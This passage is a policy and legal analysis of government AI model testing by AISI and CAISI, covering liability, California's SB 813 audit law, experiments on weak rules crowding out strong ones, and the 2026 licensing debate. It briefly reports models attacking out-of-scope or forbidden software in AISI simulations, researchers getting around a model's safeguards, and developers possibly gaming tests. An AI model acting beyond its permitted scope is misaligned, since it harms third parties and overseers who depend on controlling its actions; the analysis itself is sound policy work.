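No appeals court appears to have decided, in a reported case, how much weight a test by AISI or CAISI should carry in an injury case. The conclusions below are inferences from decisions on medical devices and pesticides, and some are firmer than others.

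Preemption is the easiest question. CAISI's agreements and the federal framework of August 2026 are voluntary, and a test imposes no requirement about how a developer must build its model or what warnings it must give. A state court that found a model defective would not contradict any federal decision. Clearance, by contrast, is a federal decision to allow a device onto the market, and injury claims can usually still proceed after it. A developer that asked a court to throw out a claim because CAISI had tested its model would almost certainly lose.

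A developer seems nearly as unlikely to qualify for a presumption like the one in Texas. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, so no agency has licensed the model, and the government has published no mandatory safety standard. A developer might have a stronger argument under Indiana's broader wording if CAISI published technical specifications, but *Kaiser* suggests that the developer would still have to show that those specifications relate to safety.

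Whether jurors would hear about the test is much less certain, and a judge could reasonably admit or exclude the evidence. A developer could argue that a careful company lets outsiders look for faults and repairs the ones they find, and that the jury cannot judge its conduct fairly without knowing it did this. The argument is strongest if the tester found the weakness that later caused harm and the developer had fixed what it could. It resembles Campbell's reason for admitting evidence of the FDA's role in the filter cases.

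The claimant could reply that the test is even less informative than clearance, since AISI disclaims any full assessment of safety and may have tested a different version of the model. Both sides would then need a second trial about the institute, the kind of dispute the Fourth Circuit wanted to avoid. This trial would be harder to hold than one about the FDA because the institutes keep many of their methods and results confidential. A claimant who cannot examine the test has a good argument that letting the developer cite it would be unfair.

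A government test's relevance would also depend on the injury. Under section 4 of the Restatement, compliance with a standard matters only for the risks the standard addresses. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has no bearing on a claim that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself. Since the institutes concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, their work would be irrelevant to many of the injuries ordinary users might suffer.

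Test results can hurt the developer too. To hold a company liable for carelessness, the claimant usually has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and a pre-release government report of the same behaviour would be powerful evidence of that. OpenAI knew when it released GPT-6 Astra that the model had attacked out-of-scope software in AISI's simulations. If the public version did something similar to a real company, the victim's lawyers would want to show the jury AISI's result. OpenAI could answer that AISI had switched off safeguards that customers' versions keep, and the jury would have to decide whether those safeguards were an adequate response. A vague statement that the government tested a model may reassure customers, but if the judge allowed the subject at all, the details would come out in court.

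California has made foreseeability more important. Under Assembly Bill 316, which became law in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's text at CalMatters preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer may still argue that extensive testing gave no sign of the danger.

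Claimants face obstacles unrelated to testing. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product" under product liability law, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The victim of a cyberattack would also have to explain why the developer should pay for a crime that someone else committed with its model. If a developer wins such a case, its government-tested label may have had little effect on the outcome.

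British law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a producer a defence if the defect is attributable to compliance with a legal requirement, but AISI imposes no legal requirements. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the High Court treated compliance with regulatory standards as relevant to whether a product was defective, and possibly as weighty evidence, but not as a complete defence. An English judge could therefore consider an AISI test, but would have trouble giving it as much weight as regulatory approval. It is unclear whether the 1987 Act covers software supplied over the internet.

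### California's retreat from a certification shield

Legislators can give a test more weight than judges would. The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which at first offered developers almost complete protection but eventually offered very little.

Under the early 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would be an affirmative defence, according to LegiPlex. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

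The shield would have depended on private certifiers over which the state had limited control. Each organization applying to be a certifier would have submitted its own plan for reducing risk, and the attorney general could not have modified it, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis noted. The applicant would also have audited its own independence from the industry. Medical device makers get protection from injury claims only after the FDA has reviewed the product and allowed its sale. This bill would have given AI developers comparable protection based on a private body's certification.

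A later version of the bill replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators then dropped both the presumption and the certifying bodies. They also dropped a 2026 plan, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, for a state commission that would write two sets of standards for auditors, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for safety.

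Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, so developers can release a model without an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney says that the law takes effect on 1 January, but developers may have to wait a year or more for a designated auditor. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

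Under the final law, if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The bill first offered a complete defence, then a presumption, and in its final form treats the audit as evidence. The law also states that it is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system.

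This is close to the Restatement's approach, except that the Restatement gives weight to compliance with a standard, while the California law, oddly, gives weight to the fact that an audit took place. Read literally, the law would make an audit that found serious faults as relevant as one that found none. That need not favour the developer, because the claimant could use a bad audit as proof that the company knew about the danger. But a jury that hears only that an audit took place learns very little.

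The sentence may also make it harder for a judge to exclude an audit altogether. In *Cisson*, Bard could not present evidence of regulatory clearance to the jury, partly because clearance had so little relevance. California's legislature has now declared that an audit under an identified standard is relevant. But state and federal judges can exclude relevant evidence that would mislead a jury, and the new law does not clearly remove that power. Appeal courts will have to decide how the law affects the power to exclude.

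Much will depend on the standards. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and it may draw on standards that developers have published. An auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it examines, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The standard may not be weak, but a claimant would have good reason to tell the jury where it came from.

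A test by AISI or CAISI would probably not count as an audit under the new law. The definition of an AI auditor covers people, partnerships, academic institutions, nonprofits and corporations, but does not mention government bodies. The sentence on injury cases does not specify who must perform the audit, so a developer could argue that a government test qualifies if it follows an identified standard. But no such standard exists yet, and testing for dangerous abilities is different from checking a company's internal controls against state law.

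### Other statutes, and the price of a veto

Texas already gives some legal protection for testing. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids a few uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave, whether or not a government body did the test. But only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the protection does not stop an injured person from suing under ordinary law.

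Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so no such law gives developers a defence based on CAISI testing. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model but would not need to have the government test it.

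A federal statute could easily change the legal position. Suppose Congress required CAISI to review every frontier model's safeguards before release, made developers keep the safeguards it approved, and barred states from imposing any requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. After *Durnell*, a court would probably hold that a person injured by a model could not sue over the design of those safeguards, even if CAISI had missed the danger, unless the developer had broken the terms of its approval.

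People who want licensing because access-only testing is too weak therefore have reason to check how a licensing bill treats lawsuits. A veto might keep some dangerous models off the market, but a clause like the one in the pesticide law could leave people harmed by an approved model without compensation. Congress can avoid this by stating that approval does not bar claims under state law, much as California made an audit relevant but not conclusive. Congress could also bar claims without creating a veto, so that people injured by a model that passed a test would lose the right to sue even though the government had no power to block its release.

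## Experiments on whether weak rules reduce support for strong ones

Critics claim that access-only testing makes licensing harder to win. If they are right, it is a case of crowding out, in which a weak measure reduces support for a strong one. Economists explained why companies might want crowding out well before the main experiments on it.

### Lobbying when a weak measure already exists

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves to avoid a law. Consumers would gain from the law, but they have to spend time and money lobbying for it. A company that voluntarily cuts its pollution reduces the benefit the law would add. If it cuts enough, the law is no longer worth that time and money, so consumers don't lobby for it.

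Suppose that a strong law is worth 10 to citizens and costs them 6 to win, a net gain of 4. If companies take a voluntary measure worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than it costs. Citizens therefore don't lobby, and they gain 5 instead of 4. Companies could also prevent lobbying with a slightly weaker measure, as long as it was worth more than 4. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which voluntary restraint benefits some people and harms nobody, once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

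The good result depends on citizens valuing the measure correctly. If it is worth nothing but they believe it is worth 5, they don't lobby, and they end up with 0 instead of 4. Critics make this charge against access-only testing. In general, let B be the benefit of the law, c the cost of winning it, v the true value of the weak measure and b the value citizens believe it has. Citizens stop lobbying when b > B − c, and they lose out if v < B − c. So even a test with some value can do harm. If it is worth 2 but citizens believe it is worth 5, they end up with 2 instead of 4.

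The table adds two cases that favour defenders of testing.

| Situation | True value of the weak measure | Believed value | Cost of winning the law | Do citizens lobby? | Citizens end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak measure | None | None | 6 | Yes | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Useful measure | 5 | 5 | 6 | No | 5 |
| Empty measure that people trust | 0 | 5 | 6 | No | 0 |
| Empty measure that makes the law easier to win | 0 | 5 | 3 | Yes | 10 − 3 = 7 |
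| Modest measure, law out of reach | 2 | 2 | 12 | No | 2 |

Defenders argue that testing prepares the way for licensing. If it does, and so halves the effort needed to pass a licensing law, citizens lobby for the law even though they overrate the tests, and they end up better off than if the tests had never existed.

The last row reflects a point in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000), which studies agreements in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. These agreements resemble AISI and CAISI testing more closely than purely private restraint does, because developers get free expert testing and can mention it at launch. Earlier economists had treated such agreements as a low-cost way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools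 that a government uses when political opposition has already made a tax impossible, in which case the agreement is not what prevents the tax.

The United States in 2026 looks more like Lyon's case than Britain does. President Trump's executive order disclaims licensing, so CAISI's tests may have displaced very little in the short run. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has asked for a regulator with power to block releases, and that proposal could lose votes if people believe AISI is already handling the problem.

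Some evidence supports the part of the model about companies. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat rose. If AI developers behave similarly, they will cooperate most with government testers while licensing remains a real possibility. The finding does not establish that citizens then stopped asking for a law, which is the part of the model that matters most to the critics.

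Weak rules may also do harm by delaying strong ones. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model that includes boycotts as well as laws. In it, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but postpones action. Delay would do more harm in AI than in many industries, because AI models improve so quickly that a licensing law that came a few years late might miss the models it was meant for.

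### Voluntary programmes by companies

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on three groups that can demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists. When companies adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes, this dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules.

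The result for officials matters most for AI, because officials are more likely than the public to know that the institutes exist. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that weak rules can reduce support for strong ones even among people with professional knowledge. The result for activists is also surprising, since one might expect them to suspect a company's motives.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. By that logic, the government-tested label would reduce support for licensing most when all the leading developers take part, and less when one refuses a test. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI may have reminded people why a voluntary scheme is not enough.

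The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a company that joins an environmental programme promises to restrain its own behaviour, whereas a developer that submits a model for testing only agrees to let someone examine it. People who notice the difference should give the developer less credit. But these experiments studied promises made by companies, and a test by a government institute may seem more like regulation.

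*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports crowding out in a different area, the conduct of companies abroad. These companies are mostly subject to the host country's rules, and several rich countries have debated whether to regulate this conduct through their own laws or rely on voluntary codes. The study used a national referendum, which gives it an advantage over experiments with imaginary policies because people facing a real vote have a reason to think about what a law would do.

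Two empirical legal studies examined whether people become more or less willing to support a law after companies adopt the practice it would require. People might think that the private sector has dealt with the problem, or they might realise for the first time that there is a problem to regulate. The results suggested that announced changes in corporate practice can increase rather than reduce support for legislation, although the effect varied with political orientation.

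These results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of law. The legal studies covered laws that would make everyone do what some companies already did, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. If the same distinction holds for AI, voluntary testing could raise support for a law requiring testing while lowering support for licensing. The critics would then be right about licensing, and defenders would be right that testing helps build support for a law, though a weaker one than the critics want. No experiment described here tested both kinds of law together, so this remains a guess.

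### A nudge and a carbon tax

The most detailed evidence comes from six American experiments published in 2019. They tested whether a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything, reduces support for a tax. In the main version, the nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and the strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later versions, everyone decided on both policies, but in different orders.

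| Comparison | Participants | Support for the strong policy without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 401 | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
| Same, with the tax's costs spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| Costly tax, green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
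| Carbon tax, order of decisions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Expansion of social security, nudge about pensions, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Policy school alumni, carbon tax, order varied | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Policy school alumni, social security, order varied | 320 | 64% | 54% (not significant) |

Support fell in every comparison except the one that paired the carbon tax with an unrelated pension nudge. If participants had simply disliked adopting two policies at once, that nudge would have reduced support for the tax too. Deciding on the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt the nudge.

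The alumni had trained in public policy, and more than half had held a job in which they influenced it. They were still much less likely to back the carbon tax after deciding on the nudge. Only 641 of the 4,455 alumni contacted finished the survey, so they may not represent the school's graduates, let alone policymakers. Even so, their results agree with what Malhotra and colleagues found among officials.

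Some of this loss of support could be sensible. A participant who thinks the nudge achieves part of the goal at almost no cost has less reason to want a tax, just as citizens in the lobbying model are right to settle for a measure worth 5. But participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more. This mistake explains only part of the loss, because people who knew the tax was more effective were also less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available. The researchers suspected wishful thinking, meaning that people exaggerate what a painless remedy can do because they want to avoid a painful one.

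In the last experiment, either of two pieces of information removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70% among people who decided on it first and 60% among those who decided on the nudge first. Two other groups also decided on the nudge first, but received more information. Support was 72% in the group told that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 73% in the group told that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes.

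Support for the nudge was 79% among people told how little it would do and 82% among those not told, a difference small enough to be chance. This is the most hopeful result in the literature for AI testing. It suggests that an institute could say plainly what its tests don't do without losing public support for them, and that people who understood the limits would be more open to licensing.

The experiment's result calls for caution, because the 10-point drop that the information removed was just short of statistical significance, although the rise that followed was significant. The participants also read the information immediately before deciding, as in Schwartz and Woloshin's drug trial, whereas a legislator who read AISI's caveats a year earlier may not recall them when a licensing bill comes up.

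### When people feel that enough has been done

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel, then a graduate student in political science at Stanford University, reported that people became less supportive of climate policy after thinking about what their households had already done, if they believed those efforts amounted to sufficient progress.

The experiment drew on a campaign to save electricity in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. The others either read about it without a checklist or received no information. People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to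 support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

*Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes several follow-up tests. Werfel sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it before, and those who ticked the most boxes moved furthest against government action. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. These results fit the idea that people need to feel real progress before they relax. However, the number of boxes each person ticked was not assigned, so those who ticked many may have differed in other ways.

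In another test, people who ticked a single box to say that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. This result fits the idea less well, because they had reported an opinion rather than an achievement. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, but the results were inconclusive. He warned against applying his findings to people who spend their lives campaigning for environmental policy.

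If an impression of progress is what reduces support for stronger rules, the way an institute describes its work could affect support for licensing. A passing mention that someone tested a model might have no effect, while CAISI's statement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations might suggest that the job was nearly done. Officials like to give counts of tests, but these counts don't show how many dangerous models the tests stopped.

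An experiment in New Zealand also found crowding out. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, small rural properties whose owners usually earn their living elsewhere. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports that this reduced support for national climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to reduce support for biodiversity policy, much as the pension nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax. Testing AI models for cyberattack and weapons risks might therefore reduce support for licensing frontier models but not for, say, rules on children's use of chatbots.

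*Moderating spillover*, by contrast, reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can even increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. This should reassure defenders of AI testing, since developers would bear most of the direct cost of licensing. Users might wait longer for new models or pay more for them, but few would feel this as much as a higher petrol price.

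That evidence is only partly reassuring, because the voluntary programmes in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments reduced support for rules whose costs fall on industry. One possible explanation is that people judge their own efforts differently from a company's. Someone who recycles may come to see herself as caring about the environment and so support a law, whereas a company's programme doesn't change how she sees herself and only makes the problem seem smaller. AI testing is done by other people, so it resembles the company's programme.

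Other research also suggests that people support government action less when they think enough is already being done. In two studies of climate policy, with 610 and 270 participants, people who thought others were doing too little for the environment were more likely to support government action. A test label that persuades people developers are behaving responsibly could therefore reduce support for a law, and a report of careless behaviour could increase it.

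*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews ways to promote small actions without reducing support for stronger policies. One recommendation is to present the small actions as steps towards a larger goal. AISI could describe its tests as groundwork for whatever rules Parliament decides to make. American officials would find this harder because their government has ruled out licensing, so they could not honestly present its voluntary tests as a step towards it.

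### Surveys on AI regulation

Recent surveys on AI do not examine whether a weak rule reduces support for a strong one, but they do identify some of the beliefs through which government testing might reduce that support.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between AI policies with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international to national regulation. However, respondents in Brazil slightly preferred that technology companies regulate themselves, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. If most people want the government in charge, a government test may satisfy more of their demand for regulation than a company's own promise would. The test could then weaken support for licensing more than the promise would, at least among people who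 do not ask what the government can do with the result.

In the same survey, support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about AI. A good test result might make AI seem less risky and reduce support for a strict law, while a bad one might do the opposite. Developers who welcome government testing as a source of public confidence risk reducing that confidence if the tests find problems and the public hears about them.

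*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government were more supportive of both mild and strong AI regulation, and that high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. Competent public testing might raise both kinds of trust, so its effect on support for licensing could be positive, negative or close to zero. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, however, found no link between trust in government and support for regulation. Both surveys measured only associations, so neither can show that changing someone's trust would change their view of a law.

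### How closely AI testing resembles the experiments

The carbon tax experiments come closest to AI testing in one respect, because the weak policy was the government's own. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments studied action by companies, and Werfel's studied action by households. But the nudge was a proposal that participants could accept or reject, whereas AISI has been testing models since 2023. People may find a policy that has existed for years less exciting than a new one, or they may have come to rely on it.

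The experiments also recorded people's answers only once, usually a few minutes after they had read about the weak measure. Licensing would take years to pass, and in that time the effect might fade or a serious incident might outweigh it. The effect might also grow if every new model came with another announcement that a government had tested it.

A drop in support does not always change the outcome. In the first carbon tax experiment, support fell by 15 points but the tax kept its majority. In a later experiment, where participants decided on the nudge first, support fell by 18 points and the tax lost its majority. A popular AI law could survive a drop that would defeat a contested one. Legislators also respond to party leaders, donors and lobbyists, so strong public support is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass.

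Government tests differ from the measures in these experiments mainly because they produce news. An energy nudge generates no published evidence of its own inadequacy, and the companies in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments were not inviting inspectors who might embarrass them. A voter who reads AISI's reports of models attacking forbidden targets learns of a danger and that AISI has no power to act on it. Weak testing that is reported candidly may therefore increase support for licensing, while testing whose results stay secret gives the public only the reassurance of its name. On this reasoning, the critics' charge of false credibility is more plausible for CAISI since June 2026 than for AISI.

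A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly give people, ideally including legislative staff, one of several short descriptions of a new AI model. One would not mention testing, and another would say only that a government institute had tested the model. Others would add that the institute could not have stopped the release, that the test result was bad, or both. Participants would then say whether they supported compulsory testing and whether they supported licensing. If the bare mention of a test reduced support for licensing and the sentence about the institute's powers restored it, the remedy would be better labelling. That would not be enough if support stayed low even among people who understood that the institute had no veto.

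## How AI testing has been used in the debate over licensing

The experiments suggest that a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one. In the public debate of 2026, some people used voluntary AI testing as an argument against a veto, while others used the same testing institutes as an argument for more powers. Few on either side relied on the test results.

### Voluntary testing as an alternative to a veto

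In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of new AI models before release. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos had apparently prompted the idea. Turner Loesel, an analyst at the American think tank the James Madison Institute, opposed such a review. Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) argued that the administration "does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals", because CAISI already evaluates frontier models with their developers' consent.

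Critics of access-only testing expect to hear this argument. Loesel called CAISI's evaluations rigorous, but he cited no findings from them and did not discuss what should happen if a developer ignored a bad result. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments the following month, so outsiders now have even less evidence of how rigorous they are.

Most of Loesel's article is about how a veto could be abused politically. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to generative AI in 2023. Loesel wrote that regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. He feared that an American president with similar power could extract concessions unrelated to safety. This objection does not depend on whether CAISI tests models.

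The export controls on Mythos and Fable five weeks later partly supported his argument. On lifting them, the Commerce Secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But the government obtained those promises without an AI licensing law, so rejecting one does not remove the danger.

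Loesel cited *Kicking the Tires* by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier (2026), which had made a different case two days earlier. Ball and Frazier asked whether the president could make developers submit their models for vetting. The most promising statute was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. It also lets officials gather information from companies, such as by inspecting their books and records. Ball and Frazier concluded that forcing a company to hand over an AI model did not fit neatly into any of these powers.

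That is a claim about what a president can do without Congress. It does not imply that voluntary testing is enough or that Congress would be wrong to pass a licensing law.

Under their alternative, test results would also have consequences. Developers would share models with new capabilities two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model would expose critical infrastructure to attack, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If that agency's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could pay for help finding weaknesses and protecting networks. Nobody would stop the release, but potential victims would have time to prepare.

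Ball and Frazier also appealed to developers' self-interest, describing a voluntary framework as "the one most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". The same strategy appears in Maxwell and colleagues' model of lobbying. The remark is good evidence that informed people expect voluntary testing to make a mandatory framework less likely and think developers will find this attractive, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

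President Trump's order of 2 June gave supporters of voluntary testing much of what they wanted. But the administration had opposed AI regulation since its first day and might have made the same choice even if CAISI had never existed.

Hatheway (2026) used CAISI to support the opposite argument. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published the same day as Loesel's article, she wrote that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight", and cited CAISI, with its voluntary agreements, as an existing example of a similar arrangement. The two writers also understood the White House proposal differently. Loesel thought it would effectively require the government's permission for a release, while Hatheway noted that, according to the Times, a review would not necessarily lead to a model being blocked.

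### Competence as a reason for more power

In Britain, people who want stronger powers often praise the existing tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator in a report published on 13 July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release, and intervene when harm was identified. The institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but said that AISI still depended on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

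A regulator that can set conditions has more flexibility than one that can only permit or refuse a release. It could, for example, allow a release only to vetted users or only with certain safeguards switched on.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was much more critical of the tests in 2024, when it warned that developers could game them. By 2026 it saw AISI's expertise as something a regulator could build on. This gives limited support to the defenders' view that testing prepares the way for stronger rules. The institute already wanted approval powers in 2024, and AISI's success gave it a better argument for them.

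Members of Parliament have also asked for more over time. In May 2024 a Commons committee wanted the next government to name developers that refused pre-deployment tests and to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked powers, according to a statement carried by Wired-Gov. In November 2026, after three years of testing, the Commons business committee asked for a bill and a regulator that could prohibit deployment. These were different committees in different parliaments, so the contrast does not show that anyone changed their mind.

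The UK government had planned to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. No such bill had appeared by December 2026. Government testing could be part of the reason, since ministers who can already examine new models may see less need to spend parliamentary time on a law. But the government also wants AI investment and has kept closer to American policy than to the European Union's, which would make it reluctant to legislate even without the testing.

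Developers have offered something like a voluntary veto. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the business committee how they would respond to a warning from AISI or the intelligence services. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could pause the training or deployment of a model it controlled, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

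If companies keep these promises, a veto would add less than its supporters think. But the company would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and it may be hard to convince a developer to abandon an expensive model. Both men also said they cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts. Despite these assurances, the committee asked for statutory powers the following month.

### What Britain's AI minister said

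Kanishka Narayan, who joined the cabinet as AI minister in July 2026, told Reuters that if circumstances changed and regulation seemed a useful way to protect the public, "of course, we will look at it". Sandle reported the interview on 3 August in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* and took Narayan to mean that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing proved insufficient. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* went further, saying he would consider regulation "to force testing before deployment". Narayan's quoted words do not mention compulsory testing, so it is safer to describe them as conditional openness to some kind of regulation.

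Narayan also said it was "really, really unique" that AISI could test almost every Western frontier model before release. He had also pointed to this access in Parliament on 8 July, but said that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek. Citing existing access in answer to a question about legislation is a mild argument for waiting. It is much weaker than Loesel's argument, because Narayan never claimed that access made a law unnecessary.

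His argument became harder to make in September, when AISI lost access to some new models after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold them back. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. After access returned, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Narayan as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

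A British law compelling access might not have prevented this, because developers would have had to choose between the law and a request from their own government. A law that kept untested models off the British market would have given them a stronger reason to seek Washington's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded instead that AISI should depend less on early access and help build a British industry of private testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify.

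The loss of access did not lead ministers to propose a bill. Narayan said at his party's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He gave reasons unrelated to AISI, arguing that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law.

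In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, created after laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison helps explain why he values AISI's expertise, but AISI has the opposite problem because its capable inspectors have no law to enforce.

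Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. One of its four aims is to enable independent evaluation of risks, and his government has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Burnham had already seen AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra when he chose this course. Twelve days before his statement, the business committee had warned that pursuing international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

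### American bills and proposals

Two American bills would have strengthened CAISI in 2026 without giving it a veto. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted one of them, the Great American AI Act. As Transformer described the draft in July, it would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the private organisations that audit AI models. The models themselves would not need licences. A frontier developer would have to employ a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The representatives had not introduced the bill, and most Democrats objected to the breadth of a clause overriding state laws.

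The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered at the end of June, is more modest. It would write CAISI's current role into law, raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expected the bill to let CAISI do much the same work slightly better.

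Such a law could be a first step towards licensing, because CAISI would be harder for a hostile administration to close and Congress would have a study of further powers to consider. But it could also make access-only testing permanent, because legislators who had just given CAISI a statute and more money might feel they had dealt with the problem, as participants did in the nudge experiments.

Other proposals drew on the Commerce Department's improvised use of export controls in June. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would require companies to report incidents and have a formal procedure for responding to them, with responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports his complaint that the department had to resort to an export law to hold up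 Mythos and Fable.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) used the same episode to argue for a statutory review agency with emergency powers. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The order came within about 24 hours, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser argues that a country without a trusted public reviewer ends up acting on one company's claims about another. If his account is right, a private company's test did more to stop a model than any known result from CAISI.

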